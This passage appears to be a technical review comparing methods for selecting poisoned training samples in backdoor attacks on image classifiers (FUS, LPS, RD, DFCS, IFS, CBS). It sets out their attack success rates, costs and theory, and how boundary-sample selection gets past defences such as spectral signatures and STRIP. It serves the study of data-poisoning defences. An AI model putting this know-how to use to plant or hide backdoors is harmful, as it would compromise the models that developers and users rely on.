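Because DFCS never uses the trigger, it can't avoid pictures on which a particular trigger barely shows.

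The aim is to choose a set S with a low coverage error:

Δ₂(S) = (1/n) Σ min ‖h_i − h_s‖²,

where n is the number of candidates, the sum runs over all of them, and the minimum is over the chosen samples s. In words, take each candidate, find the chosen sample most like it, square the distance between them and average the results. Because the features have length 1, the squared distance equals 2 × (1 − cosine similarity). DFCS therefore uses the same basic measure as PFS, but to compare different pictures with each other.

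Suppose a single unscaled feature places six candidates at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12. Choosing 1 and 11 gives a coverage error of 4/6, or about 0.67. Choosing 11 and 12 gives 303/6, or 50.5, because neither is close to the first three candidates. A method that scored each candidate separately could easily choose 11 and 12 if both had high scores.

Choosing the picture nearest the centre is also the best choice within a fixed group. For a group of m pictures with centre μ, the total squared distance to a chosen picture s is

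Σ ‖h_i − μ‖² + m × ‖h_s − μ‖².

The first part is the same whichever picture the attacker chooses, and the second is smallest for the picture nearest the centre. K-means doesn't always find the best groups, so DFCS doesn't guarantee the lowest coverage error.

### Why coverage might strengthen the backdoor

Yang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for reducing the coverage error. They start from their gradient-based estimate of how much poisoning one candidate would help the trigger work on a given test picture. They compare the average of this effect over the whole candidate pool with its average over the chosen samples, and prove that the difference is at most

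η × (L × √Δ₂ + M × Γ).

The constant η sets the overall scale of the effects.

The first term measures how poorly the chosen samples cover the candidates. The proof replaces each candidate with the chosen sample most like it, and L is the maximum rate at which a sample's effect can change with its features. If every candidate has a close representative, the replacement introduces little error. The proof assumes that pictures with similar features also have similar effects on the victim, which isn't guaranteed when the encoder was trained on other data.

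The second term measures groups of unequal size. Every poisoned sample appears once in the training data and so counts equally, but one may represent many more candidates than another. If w_s is the share of candidates that sample s represents and B is the number of poisoned samples, then

Γ = Σ |w_s − 1/B|,

and M is the largest effect that any chosen sample can have. With two groups containing 90% and 10% of the candidates, each sample has a weight of 50%, so Γ = 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. With two equal groups, Γ is 0. K-means doesn't force the groups to be equal, so DFCS directly targets only the coverage term.

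The bound measures how well a set reproduces the average effect of the pool, whereas an attacker wants the strongest effect available. Random choice also matches the pool average in expectation, but in this theory a set with good coverage deviates less from that average on each test picture. This could still raise ASR. If a random set contains no pictures resembling frogs on dark backgrounds, the trigger may fail on such pictures at test time, even though the backdoor works on others. But the theory describes only small changes around one fixed set of weights, so it can't predict how large the gain should be after full training.

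Yang and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with BadNets and 20 poisoned images, comparing 11 ways of choosing samples. Methods with a higher √Δ₂ tended to reproduce the average effect less accurately (rank correlation 0.81). The correlation between Γ and the error from unequal groups was 0.45, which could easily arise by chance with 11 points. The researchers calculated the effects only for the final layer of one clean network.

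### Coverage, class balance or typical pictures?

Part of DFCS's lead over random choice in this setting, 98.3% against 81.2%, might come from a better mixture of original classes, since 20 random pictures can easily include six trucks and no deer. Yang and colleagues tested this and other explanations with selections that keep only some features of DFCS:

| Alternative selection | What it keeps from DFCS | DFCS's lead in ASR | Runs DFCS won |
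|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with matched classes | Number of pictures from each class | 11.0 points | 5 of 5 |
| Random picture from each group | The 20 groups | 7.4 points | 5 of 5 |
| Grouping within each class | Number from each class, and central pictures | 1.4 points | 4 of 5 |

The mix of classes can't explain most of DFCS's gain. DFCS beat class-matched random selection by 11.0 points, which puts the latter at about 87.4%, roughly six points above ordinary random selection. Xia and colleagues found that matching classes made almost no difference for FUS, but they poisoned hundreds of images, and a random sample of that size is already fairly balanced.

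The control that takes a random picture from each group is harder to interpret. It includes a picture from every part of the candidate pool, yet it trails DFCS by 7.4 points. Yang and colleagues point out that its coverage error is higher, because a random picture represents its group less well than a central one. But central pictures may also be more typical of what they show, and Wei and colleagues had already had success with typical pictures. The gain could come from better coverage, more typical pictures or both. An experiment could separate these explanations by choosing equally central pictures from only a few of the groups, but none of these controls does this.

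Another experiment shows that spreading the samples out isn't enough. Yang and colleagues replaced k-means with k-center, which minimises the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest chosen sample. ASR fell to about 51%, far below random choice, and varied widely between runs. K-center may choose an odd picture because that picture is far from all the others. A set of 20 such pictures is very diverse, but it represents few of the pictures on which the trigger has to work. The other grouping methods they tried all gave mean ASRs of at least 95%.

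The choice of encoder mattered much less. Five pretrained encoders gave mean ASRs between 95.5% and 98.3%. With DFCS's usual encoder, the ASR was at least 97.4% on three convolutional victim models and 89.7% on one that combined convolutions with a transformer. All these results come from the team that designed DFCS, and most concern one trigger, one dataset and 20 poisoned pictures. When the team varied the number of poisoned pictures in this setting, they tested only 17 to 20, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether coverage still helps when the attacker can poison hundreds.

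Judging a set by its coverage is also indirect, because it relies on the assumption that pictures with different features complement each other. Muhamed and colleagues measure the success of whole sets directly. Their method, SAILS, searches for the strongest poison set within a limited number of fine-tuning runs of a language model. Across their three backdoors, it raised attack success by an average of 30 percentage points over the strongest methods based on influence, which estimate how much training examples affect the result. The gain depends on trial attacks, which PFS and DFCS avoid.

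## Which method gives the most attack success for the same number of poisoned samples?

No published experiment seems to compare FUS, LPS and RD. Zhu and colleagues tested LPS against FUS, and Yang and colleagues tested RD against FUS. Ranking all three therefore means combining results from papers whose experiments were very different.

### Why results from different papers don't line up

These are the main differences between the studies' CIFAR-10 experiments:

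| Study | Poisoned samples | Rates | Triggers | Surrogate and victim | Figures reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Added to the clean data | Mostly 1% to 3.5% | Blended | VGG-16; four victims | Best of 3 runs (30 for random choice) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Replace the originals | 0.054% to 0.864% | Five types | ResNet-18; ResNet-34 | Mean of 3 runs |
| Wu and colleagues | Replace the originals | 0.06% to 0.14% | Yellow patch | ResNet-18; mostly the same network | Mean of 3 runs (10 for random choice) |
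| Wei and colleagues | Replace the originals | 0.5% to 1.5% | Patch and Blended, often faint | VGG-16; ResNet-18 | Mean of 3 runs |
| Yang and colleagues | Replace the originals | 0.04% | BadNets and Blended | PreActResNet-18; ResNet-18 | Mean of 5 runs |

The results for random selection show how much these differences matter. With a small patch as the trigger, random selection reached an ASR of 1.7% at a poisoning rate of 0.108% in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, 91.4% at 0.10% in Wu and colleagues', and 81.2% at 0.04% in Yang and colleagues'. The experiments used different networks and training settings, and the patches may have differed in visibility. Visibility can have a large effect. When Wei and colleagues halved the strength of a patch trigger on ImageNet-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%, the ASR of both FUS and RD fell by more than 40 percentage points.

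Almost all of the gap between LPS's 5.7% at 0.108% and RD's 96.1% at 0.10% also appears when samples are chosen at random, so it doesn't show that RD is the better selector.

Comparing each selector with random choice in its own paper helps, but it doesn't give a single figure for each method. One possible measure is the share of random choice's failures that a selector removes. With the Blended trigger at a 0.864% poisoning rate, random choice fails on 10.5% of triggered test pictures and LPS on 2.5%, so LPS removes about three-quarters of the failures. On the same dataset, it removes only 4% of them with BadNets at a 0.108% poisoning rate.

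### FUS as a test case

FUS appears in more of these studies than any other deliberate selector. In its own paper, it beat random choice by two to five points at every poisoning rate in the white-box test on CIFAR-10. Its advantage on CIFAR-10 was smaller in Zhu and colleagues' tables, where it gained only 0.4 points on average and had a lower mean ASR than random choice in 15 of 35 tests. On CIFAR-100, the same tables show it ahead in 22 of 23 tests, by an average of 2.5 points.

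Much of this disagreement disappears when Zhu and colleagues' tests on all three datasets are grouped by how well random choice did:

| ASR of random choice | Tests | Median gain from FUS | Median gain from LPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 22 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10% to 50% | 22 | 0 points | 5 points |
| 50% to 90% | 36 | 3 points | 10 points |
| Above 90% | 5 | 2 points | 6 points |

The gains are rounded to the nearest point, and two tests in the second row have no FUS result. When attacks using randomly chosen samples succeeded less than half the time, FUS did better in 24 of 42 tests, little better than chance. When those attacks succeeded more often, FUS did better in 36 of 41.

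Xia and colleagues tested FUS only where random choice already worked well. In their filter ratio experiment, the setting equivalent to random choice had an ASR of 87.6% at the lowest mixing ratio and 97.0% at the highest. A median gain of two or three points in the bottom half of the table is within or close to the range they reported. The grouping is rough because it mixes datasets and triggers, and because tests of one trigger at several rates are not independent. But it suggests the two papers mostly measured FUS under different conditions and do not contradict each other.

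FUS's advantage over random choice also depends on the trigger. Xia and colleagues used Blended. FUS beat random choice in 14 of Zhu and colleagues' 15 tests with Blended and a single target class, by an average of 2.8 points. With BadNets, the average gain was 1.1 points. FUS did worst with Trojan-WM on Tiny-ImageNet, where it trailed random choice by ten points at a poisoning rate of 0.597%.

Replacing the originals seems to matter less. With the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues replaced 432 pictures with poisoned copies and measured attack success of 89.5% for random choice and 92.1% for FUS. Li and colleagues added 500 poisoned copies and measured 87.1% for random choice and 91.6% for FUS with its original filter ratio. The two experiments used different networks and gave similar results, although FUS gained less over random choice when the copies replaced the originals.

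### At which poisoning rates does selection matter?

How the attacker selects samples matters most when randomly chosen samples can plant the backdoor but the trigger still fails fairly often. The poisoning rate at which this happens depends on the trigger and the victim model.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, LPS's gain in attack success peaked at a poisoning rate of 0.216% with BadNets. With Blended, the gain was at least six percentage points at rates from 0.108% to 0.864%. With SSBA, it was negligible at rates below 0.432%.

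In other experiments, sample selection helped at much lower poisoning rates. RD and DFCS gave clear gains at rates of 0.11% and below. In He and colleagues' experiments, BadNets with randomly chosen samples already succeeded almost every time at 0.2%, close to the rate at which LPS gained most.

At poisoning rates of several percent, sample selection adds little to ASR. In Xia and colleagues' experiments with the Blended attack, FUS raised ASR over random selection by 4.5 points at a mixing ratio of 1% and by 2.1 points at 3.5%. An attacker who can poison that much data could choose samples at random, unless the aim is to poison fewer.

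### Influence-based selection

Influence-based Fair Selection (IFS), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025, estimates how much each candidate would help the trigger work on other pictures. The attacker first trains a surrogate on randomly poisoned data and adds the trigger to a set of validation pictures. Write g_V for the average gradient of the loss on those pictures, with the target class as their label, and g_i for the gradient of poisoned candidate i. Giving candidate i more weight in training should reduce the validation loss roughly in proportion to

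g_V · H⁻¹g_i,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. If H is ignored, the score is high when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions, because a training step that fits the candidate then also helps the backdoor work on the validation pictures. The RD score approximates only the length of g_i, so it can't tell a useful direction from a useless one.

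Calculating influence for every picture is slow, so IFS scores only the pictures closest to the average features of their class. On CIFAR-10, that is one picture in 30. IFS selects the same number from each class, retrains the surrogate on the new poisoned set and repeats the process for ten rounds.

Without equal shares for each class, narrowing the pool to the most typical tenth of the pictures also raised ASR on ImageNet-10, from 64.5% to 68.9%. This suggests that the influence scores rank some sets wrongly. The full pool contains every set in the smaller pool, so a search that ranked sets correctly could not do better by ignoring nine-tenths of the pictures. The scores probably overrate some unusual pictures, or give high scores to pictures that add little to one another.

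### Seven selectors in one experiment

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues compared random choice with six deliberate selectors. These included FUS and RD but not LPS. Every selector chose from the same non-target pictures and used the same trigger, number of poisoned samples and victim settings. The table gives the mean ASR and standard deviation over five runs, in percent, with the number of poisoned pictures in brackets:

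| Selector | BadNets, CIFAR-10 (20) | BadNets, Tiny-ImageNet (150) | BadNets, Imagenette (23) | Blended, CIFAR-10 (20) | Blended, Tiny-ImageNet (100) | Blended, Imagenette (94) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.2 ± 2.3 | 83.8 ± 2.3 | 68.3 ± 14.7 | 87.3 ± 4.4 | 93.3 ± 0.4 | 86.3 ± 3.9 | 83.4 |
| FUS | 86.1 ± 3.9 | 86.0 ± 2.4 | 78.7 ± 5.7 | 88.4 ± 3.4 | 93.8 ± 1.8 | 92.6 ± 3.2 | 87.6 |
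| RD | 91.1 ± 4.1 | 89.5 ± 0.3 | 87.4 ± 3.2 | 92.8 ± 1.4 | 94.4 ± 0.6 | 91.7 ± 3.4 | 91.1 |
| PFS | 85.7 ± 4.4 | 83.4 ± 1.7 | 83.4 ± 5.0 | 93.7 ± 0.6 | 93.9 ± 2.0 | 89.5 ± 2.8 | 88.2 |
| High-frequency energy | 84.3 ± 3.9 | 86.8 ± 2.5 | 84.5 ± 3.8 | 88.5 ± 2.4 | 93.9 ± 2.7 | 89.1 ± 2.7 | 87.8 |
| IFS | 86.2 ± 5.5 | 91.1 ± 1.5 | 85.4 ± 4.4 | 89.4 ± 1.4 | 94.2 ± 1.7 | 88.7 ± 4.0 | 89.1 |
| DFCS | 98.3 ± 0.7 | 93.8 ± 0.6 | 96.1 ± 1.7 | 96.4 ± 1.0 | 98.2 ± 1.1 | 95.0 ± 2.0 | 96.3 |

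DFCS had the highest attack success in all six tests, leading by 2.4 to 8.7 points. Its smallest lead, over FUS with Blended on Imagenette, could be noise given the spread across five runs. The other five leads are large compared with that spread. The pretrained encoder alone can't explain these leads, because PFS used the same encoder and averaged eight points lower.

The order below DFCS is less certain. RD came second in three tests, and FUS, PFS and IFS came second in one each. RD's average is two points above IFS's and 3.5 above FUS's. The averages for FUS, PFS and high-frequency energy are within 0.7 points of each other, so the experiment gives no good reason to prefer one of them on ASR.

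Choosing samples deliberately didn't always make the attack more consistent. With BadNets on Imagenette, random choice had a standard deviation of 14.7 points, far higher than any other method's. But on CIFAR-10 with the same trigger, random choice varied less than FUS, RD, PFS, high-frequency energy or IFS. Wu and colleagues had reported smaller variances for FUS and RD than for random choice.

Yang and colleagues tested their own method, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. Their results call for caution because IFS did much worse when another group tested it. IFS beat FUS, RD and high-frequency energy in nearly every test in Wei and colleagues' paper, but lost to RD in five of six tests in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The difference may be legitimate, because Wei and colleagues concentrated on faint triggers, for which an even spread over the classes matters more.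 Researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than its competitors because they know it best.

LPS may well be better than RD, but only a direct comparison could establish it. The available results allow an indirect comparison through FUS. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, LPS's median gain was nearly four times that of FUS when random choice succeeded 50% to 90% of the time. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, RD's average gain over random choice was nearly twice that of FUS, and DFCS's was three times that of FUS. These ratios would put LPS level with DFCS or above it, but the LPS figure comes from the team that designed LPS, and the two experiments used different versions of FUS. Yang and colleagues kept target-class pictures out of the pool for every selector, while the original FUS can waste places on them.

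### What each search costs

The selectors differ far more in computation than in ASR. This table counts how many epochs the attacker trains a surrogate on poisoned data:

| Selector | Search | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | 10 rounds of 70 epochs, after initial training | At least 700 |
| FUS, original setting | 10 rounds of 60 | 600 |
| FUS, as Wu and colleagues budget it | 10 rounds of 30 | 300 |
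| FUS++ | 2 rounds of 60 | 120 |
| RD | 10 rounds of 6 | 60 |
| LPS | 15 rounds of 1 | 15 |
| PFS, DFCS and high-frequency energy | No training on poisoned data | 0 |

The total of 300 epochs for FUS is uncertain. *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks* lists 30 epochs per round in its table of search budgets, but the caption to its CIFAR-10 results gives 50, which would make the total 500.

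Counting epochs slightly understates the computation LPS needs. After each epoch, the attacker runs nearly every picture through the surrogate twice, once clean and once with the trigger. A training step consists of a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass usually takes about twice as long. The two extra forward passes therefore add about two-thirds of an epoch to each round, so the LPS search takes the equivalent of about 25 epochs. That is still about 1/24 of the computation the original FUS needs.

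IFS and FUS were by far the slowest selectors in Yang and colleagues' timings, yet both had a lower average ASR than RD, which was eight to ten times faster on CIFAR-10. IFS took 2,828 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 21,329 seconds on Tiny-ImageNet, and FUS took about as long.

### Do forgettable samples strengthen the backdoor?

FUS assumes that the poisoned samples a network often forgets contribute most to the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that networks generalise better when their poisoned samples have few forgetting events.

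The evidence for FUS comes from the removal experiments, in which taking out forgettable samples weakened the backdoor more than taking out others.

Zhu and colleagues compared whole sets of poisoned samples, each chosen by a different selector at a poisoning rate of 0.306%, or 153 images. They trained a victim model normally on each poisoned dataset and counted the forgetting events during training. LPS chose samples with fewer forgetting events and also achieved a higher ASR.

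Both results can be true, because one is about samples within a set and the other is about differences between sets. Suppose the four samples in set A have 0, 1, 2 and 5 forgetting events, and those in set B have 0, 0, 1 and 3. Set B has half as many events but could still produce the stronger backdoor. Within each set, removing the most forgotten sample could weaken the backdoor most.

A strong backdoor could also cause a low count of forgetting events, since a network that has learned the trigger well forgets few poisoned samples. If LPS's samples teach the trigger well for some other reason, such as their equal spread over the classes, the victim will forget fewer of them. We can't tell from Zhu and colleagues' histogram whether few forgetting events caused the higher ASR or resulted from it.

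Differences between the experiments may account for some of the conflict as well:

- **Poisoning rate.** In Zhu and colleagues' main results with Blended, FUS gained only 0.5 points at 0.216% but 4.8 points at 0.432%. They made the histogram at a rate between these two, where forgetting may be a poor guide. When a network has only partly learned the trigger, it may forget a sample because it was memorising that particular picture. However, FUS also beat random choice with 20 pictures in Yang and colleagues' experiment, so a small number of samples doesn't by itself make the count useless.
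- **Trigger.** Both teams used Blended, so the type of trigger can't explain the disagreement, although its strength might have differed.
- **Reference model.** Xia and colleagues counted events in a VGG-16 network trained for 60 epochs. Zhu and colleagues counted them in the victim, a ResNet-34 trained for 100. A sample that the surrogate often forgot during the search might be easy for the victim, which would weaken FUS. That alone wouldn't explain why sets with fewer events did better.
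- **Added or replaced samples.** When the attacker adds poisoned copies, the network trains on the same frog with and without the trigger, under different labels. This conflict could cause forgetting and force the network to rely on the trigger. After replacement, the correctly labelled frog is gone, so the network can memorise the poisoned picture more easily. No one seems to have tested this explanation.

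FUS and LPS may also choose more similar pictures than their explanations suggest. FUS favours pictures with low curvature and LPS favours pictures with high clean confidence, and typical pictures could tend to have both properties.

To test directly whether forgettable samples help, researchers could hold the selector's other rules fixed. They could score a large pool of candidates in many small trial attacks, then build sets with high, medium and low forgetting counts and the same number of pictures from each class. Training several victim models on each set, at poisoning rates from 0.3% to 5%, would also show whether the answer depends on the rate. Repeating the experiment with added and with replaced samples would test the last explanation in the list.

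## Does choosing effective samples make the poison easier to detect?

The comparisons so far measured ASR on undefended models. He et al. argue that a defence can change the ranking of selection methods, because the samples that strengthen a backdoor in an undefended model also tend to be the ones that outlier tests detect.

### Why typical samples stand out

He et al. measured two distances for each poisoned picture. The first is how far the clean picture lies from the centre of its own class, in the features of a model trained on clean data. The second is how far the same picture, now with the trigger, lies from the centre of the target class, in the features of the backdoored model. With both BadNets and Blended, clean pictures close to the centre of their own class tended to lie far from the centre of the target class once they had the trigger.

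Most randomly chosen pictures are close to the centre of their own class, so most of the resulting poisoned samples are far from the target class.

### Poisoning boundary samples

Confidence-driven Boundary Sampling (CBS) is the selector that He and colleagues built on this observation. The attacker trains a surrogate on clean data for 60 epochs and poisons the pictures that satisfy

|p_y(x) − p_t(x)| ≤ ε,

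where p_y is the surrogate's probability for the true class and p_t its probability for the target class. Suppose the target is "airplane" and ε is 0.2. A bird with probabilities of 0.48 for "bird" and 0.41 for "airplane" has a gap of 0.07, so the attacker poisons it. A frog with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.001 has a gap of almost 1 and stays clean. On CIFAR-10, an ε of 0.2 gives about 100 pictures, or a poisoning rate of 0.2%.

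CBS needs no trial attack and never uses the trigger, so the same selection works for several triggers. It takes 60 epochs of training, a tenth of what FUS needs. The selection depends only partly on the surrogate model. Of the 100 pictures chosen with ResNet-18, 67 were also among the 100 chosen with VGG-16.

The rule also accepts pictures that are far from the border between frogs and airplanes, such as one with probabilities of 0.05 for "frog", 0.03 for "airplane" and 0.90 for "cat". A surrogate probably misclassifies few of its own training pictures after 60 epochs, but CBS takes only 100 from 45,000, so even a few dozen such pictures could make up a large share of the selection.

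*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, tested a related rule that poisons the samples with the lowest confidence. It found that the choice of samples matters most at low poisoning rates.

### The support-vector model

The theory behind CBS uses a support vector machine, a classifier that draws the straight line leaving the widest gap between two classes. In the two-disc setting described earlier, a poisoned sample at x̃ has an outlier score of about 4‖x̃‖²/r², because a uniform disc of radius r has a variance of r²/4 in every direction. The score falls as the sample moves towards the target centre.

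Attack success pulls the other way. Write μ for the centre of the original class, a for the shift that the trigger causes, and φ for the angle between that shift and the line from μ to x̃. ASR rises with

D = ‖a‖ cos φ − ‖x̃ − μ‖/2 − r/2.

D is how far the centre of the triggered class lies beyond the new boundary, which the classifier places halfway between x̃ and the nearest edge of the original class. A poisoned sample close to the frogs brings the boundary close to them, so the trigger moves more of them across it.

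Suppose both discs have a radius of 1, the frogs are centred at −4.5 on a line, the airplanes at 0, and the trigger moves every picture 2 units towards the airplanes. Frog A sits at the edge of its class and frog B is closer to the centre:

| | Frog A | Frog B |
|---|---|---|
| Position without the trigger | −3.5 | −5.0 |
| Position with the trigger | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| Outlier score | 9 | 36 |
| New boundary | −2.5 | −3.25 |
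| D | 0 | 0.75 |
| Triggered frogs classified as airplanes | 50% | about 93% |

Frog B gives a much stronger attack and a much higher outlier score.

A weaker trigger reverses the first of these results. If it moves pictures by only 1 unit, frog B lands at −4, still inside the frog disc. No straight line can separate it from the real frogs, so the classifier leaves it misclassified, and with many training samples the boundary hardly moves. Frog A lands at −2.5, outside both discs, and the trigger works on about 20% of frogs. Frog A, the boundary sample, is then both more effective and harder to detect, with an outlier score of 25 against 64 for frog B. He and colleagues point out that an attacker using samples as distant as frog B would have to poison more of them, which also makes the attack easier to detect.

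The score formula also assumes a single poisoned sample. If 100 poisoned pictures, all at the same point, were added to 5,000 clean ones, they would increase the measured spread of the target class and pull its mean towards them. The score at distance 3 would fall from 36 to about 21, and the score at 1.5 from 9 to about 7.5. Typical samples would still stand out more, but by a smaller margin.

### What the defences look for

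*Spectral signatures*, a defense that Tran and colleagues introduced in 2018, finds the direction in which the features of all training samples with the same label vary most, then removes the samples furthest out in that direction. SPECTRE, a later version, estimates the normal spread of the features in a way that outliers can't easily distort.

STRIP mixes other images into a suspect image and checks whether the model's prediction changes. The prediction soon changes if the image is clean, but stays on the target class if it contains a trigger.

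Neural Cleanse examines the trained model. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign pictures from other classes to that class. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor, and the defender can use that pattern to repair the model.

### CBS against eight defences

He and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet-18 as the victim. Besides the defences above, they used:

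- activation clustering, which removes small, separate groups of features within a class
- SCAn, which separates what identifies a class from the ordinary variation within it
- Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which isolates samples that the model learns suspiciously quickly
- fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean pictures leave inactive.

These are the mean ASRs over five runs, in percent:

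| Defence | BadNets, random | BadNets, FUS | BadNets, CBS | Blended, random | Blended, FUS | Blended, CBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 93.6 | 89.7 | 93.1 | 86.5 |
| Spectral signatures | 0.5 | 4.7 | 20.2 | 43.7 | 42.6 | 55.7 |
| SPECTRE | 0.9 | 10.1 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 16.7 | 24.2 |
| Activation clustering | 0.6 | 14.2 | 20.5 | 77.1 | 79.6 | 77.8 |
| SCAn | 0.7 | 10.7 | 23.5 | 84.4 | 83.6 | 78.3 |
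| STRIP | 0.4 | 8.5 | 23.7 | 54.7 | 57.2 | 60.6 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 | 82.5 | 83.7 | 81.7 |
| ABL | 16.8 | 17.3 | 31.3 | 57.2 | 55.1 | 65.7 |
| Fine-pruning | 75.2 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 79.5 | 81.5 | 80.4 |

With BadNets, CBS lost about six points of ASR on the undefended model but had the highest ASR after every defence. Most of these attacks still failed about three times in four. Two of the CBS figures are uncertain because the appendix gives different values for the same tests, 23.2% after spectral signatures and 26.2% after STRIP.

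With Blended, CBS had the highest ASR against only four of the eight defences. It came last against Neural Cleanse, by two points, and against SCAn, where it was six points behind random choice. Against spectral signatures and SPECTRE, the two defences closest to the outlier test in the theory, it beat random choice by at least 12 points. That is roughly what the theory would predict, since Neural Cleanse does not examine individual training samples.

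Selection also mattered less when the trigger was already designed to evade detection. The Adaptive-Patch attack adds samples that weaken the link between the trigger and the target label. After the spectral signatures defense, its ASR was 93.1% with random selection, 92.9% with FUS and 93.7% with CBS.

The advantage with BadNets carried over to other victim models and datasets. With VGG-16 as the victim, ASR after spectral signatures was 1.9% for random choice, 3.6% for FUS and 11.8% for CBS. On ImageNet-1k, which has over 1.2 million photographs, it was 6.9% for random choice and 19.3% for CBS. On a set of traffic signs, it was 1.2% for random choice and 18.4% for CBS. The researchers left FUS out of these last two tests because it takes too long on large datasets.

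Filtering out pixel outliers did little against CBS. Removing the pictures furthest from the pixel average of their class, about 12% of the dataset, lowered the attack success rate with BadNets only from 93.6% to 90.7%. The researchers found no clear relationship between a picture's distance from its class in pixels and its distance in features.

### How steep is the trade-off?

By mixing random samples with boundary samples, an attacker can recover most of the ASR that CBS loses on undefended models. He et al. tested a mixture of 70% boundary samples and 30% random ones. With BadNets and no defence, the mixture reached an ASR of 98.5%, compared with 93.6% for CBS alone and 99.9% for random choice. After the spectral signatures defence, its ASR was 17.5%, compared with 20.2% for CBS alone, so it kept about 86% of CBS's lead over random choice.

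With 50 poisoned pictures, moving even closer to the boundary by lowering ε to 0.1 reduced ASR both with and without defences. Values of 0.25 and above raised ASR without a defence but lowered it with one. The researchers conclude that samples can be too close to the boundary as well as too far from it.

The size of the candidate pool matters more. When CBS chose 50 BadNets pictures from the whole training set, its ASR was 18.7% after the spectral signatures defense. When the attacker could alter only 500 pictures (1% of the training set) and had to choose the 50 from those, CBS had an ASR of 8.5%, compared with 2.8% for FUS and 0.6% for random choice. Boundary samples are rare, and a small pool probably runs out of them.

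Poisoning more pictures barely helped CBS get past the defences. Raising the number from 50 to 500 increased its ASR from 91.8% to 98.4% without a defence, but only from 18.7% to 24.2% after spectral signatures. A larger set has to include pictures further from the boundary, and this defence also removes more pictures when the poisoning rate is higher.

The reported differences in clean accuracy are harder to believe. With BadNets, accuracy was 92.5% for random choice, 93.2% for FUS and 95.1% for CBS. He and colleagues say this is because boundary samples disturb the decision boundary less. But then 100 randomly chosen poisoned pictures in 50,000 would have to lower accuracy by more than two points, and Zhu and colleagues found differences of only a few tenths of a point between selectors at a similar poisoning rate.

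### Was FUS easier to detect than random choice?

CBS shows that an attacker can give up some ASR to evade a defence, but not that selectors built for ASR are easier to detect. The results for FUS give little support to that idea. With BadNets, FUS had a higher ASR than random choice after all eight defences. With Blended, it was higher after five and lower after three, and most of these differences were a few points.

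The verdict changes if stealth means a small fall in ASR, which is how He and colleagues define it for their experiments. With Blended, FUS starts 3.4 points above random choice. Its ASR then falls further than that of random choice under seven of the eight defences:

| Defence, with Blended | Fall in ASR, random | Fall in ASR, FUS | Fall in ASR, CBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 46.0 | 50.5 | 30.8 |
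| SPECTRE | 80.5 | 76.4 | 62.3 |
| Activation clustering | 12.6 | 13.5 | 8.7 |
| SCAn | 5.3 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| STRIP | 35.0 | 35.9 | 25.9 |
| Neural Cleanse | 7.2 | 9.4 | 4.8 |
| ABL | 32.5 | 38.0 | 20.8 |
| Fine-pruning | 10.2 | 11.6 | 6.1 |

Measured by the fall in ASR, CBS also does best in the Neural Cleanse test, though it did not on surviving ASR. An attacker cares about the ASR that remains, so a selector that starts higher and loses a little more can still be the better choice. The fall is a better guide to whether the defence works better against one kind of sample, though it also depends on the starting ASR.

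FUS may not make the poison easier to detect, as would be expected, because it partly favours boundary samples itself. It tends to select samples from classes that resemble the target, which should bring them closer to the target class, but it also tends to select samples with low curvature, which suggests the opposite. Nobody seems to have measured where the selected samples lie in the victim model's feature space.

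He and colleagues tested the argument more directly by comparing confident and unconfident pictures. When they used BadNets to poison pictures with a gap of at least 0.9 between the two probabilities, these resisted defences even less well than randomly chosen ones. This suggests that LPS, which Zhu and colleagues describe as preferring pictures with high clean confidence, may make the poison easier to detect, and perhaps RD does too. However, a random set probably consists mostly of confident pictures already, so LPS may do little worse than random choice.

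CBS has no direct comparison with either method. Random choice and FUS are its only rivals in all of He and colleagues' experiments.

### LPS after attempts to repair the model

Zhu and colleagues tested LPS against defences and found that the more effective selection usually kept the higher ASR. All the defences they used except ABL are meant to remove the backdoor from a model that has already learned it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean data. Neural attention distillation (NAD) retrains it to match the internal activity of a fine-tuned copy. Channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP) removes the parts of the network that react most strongly to small changes in the input. I-BAU searches for changes to the input that act like a trigger and trains the model to ignore them.

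These are the ASR results on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.216%, in percent:

| Trigger | Selector | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | ABL | NAD | CLP | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Random | 69.7 | 35.8 | 3.9 | 18.9 | 1.2 | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| BadNets | FUS | 69.0 | 39.3 | 6.3 | 18.8 | 1.8 | 35.5 | 3.9 |
| BadNets | LPS | 81.9 | 51.5 | 10.9 | 23.2 | 7.3 | 39.3 | 7.0 |
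| Blended | Random | 53.2 | 33.3 | 24.4 | 30.1 | 23.6 | 32.5 | 9.8 |
| Blended | FUS | 49.0 | 34.0 | 21.7 | 29.2 | 25.2 | 38.5 | 6.3 |
| Blended | LPS | 59.7 | 34.7 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 26.0 | 37.7 | 9.2 |
| Trojan-WM | Random | 89.4 | 86.4 | 46.6 | 51.7 | 43.2 | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| Trojan-WM | FUS | 82.9 | 68.7 | 35.5 | 48.9 | 40.5 | 6.7 | 12.0 |
| Trojan-WM | LPS | 93.8 | 86.9 | 30.1 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 59.2 | 9.7 |

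LPS had the highest ASR in 14 of these 18 tests with a defence. Its clearest loss was with Trojan-WM under fine-pruning, where it was 4.3 points ahead of random choice before the defence and 16.5 points behind after it. Its largest win was with the same trigger under CLP, where its ASR was 59.2% while the other two selectors fell below 7%. No spread between runs is reported for either result, so either could be due to chance.

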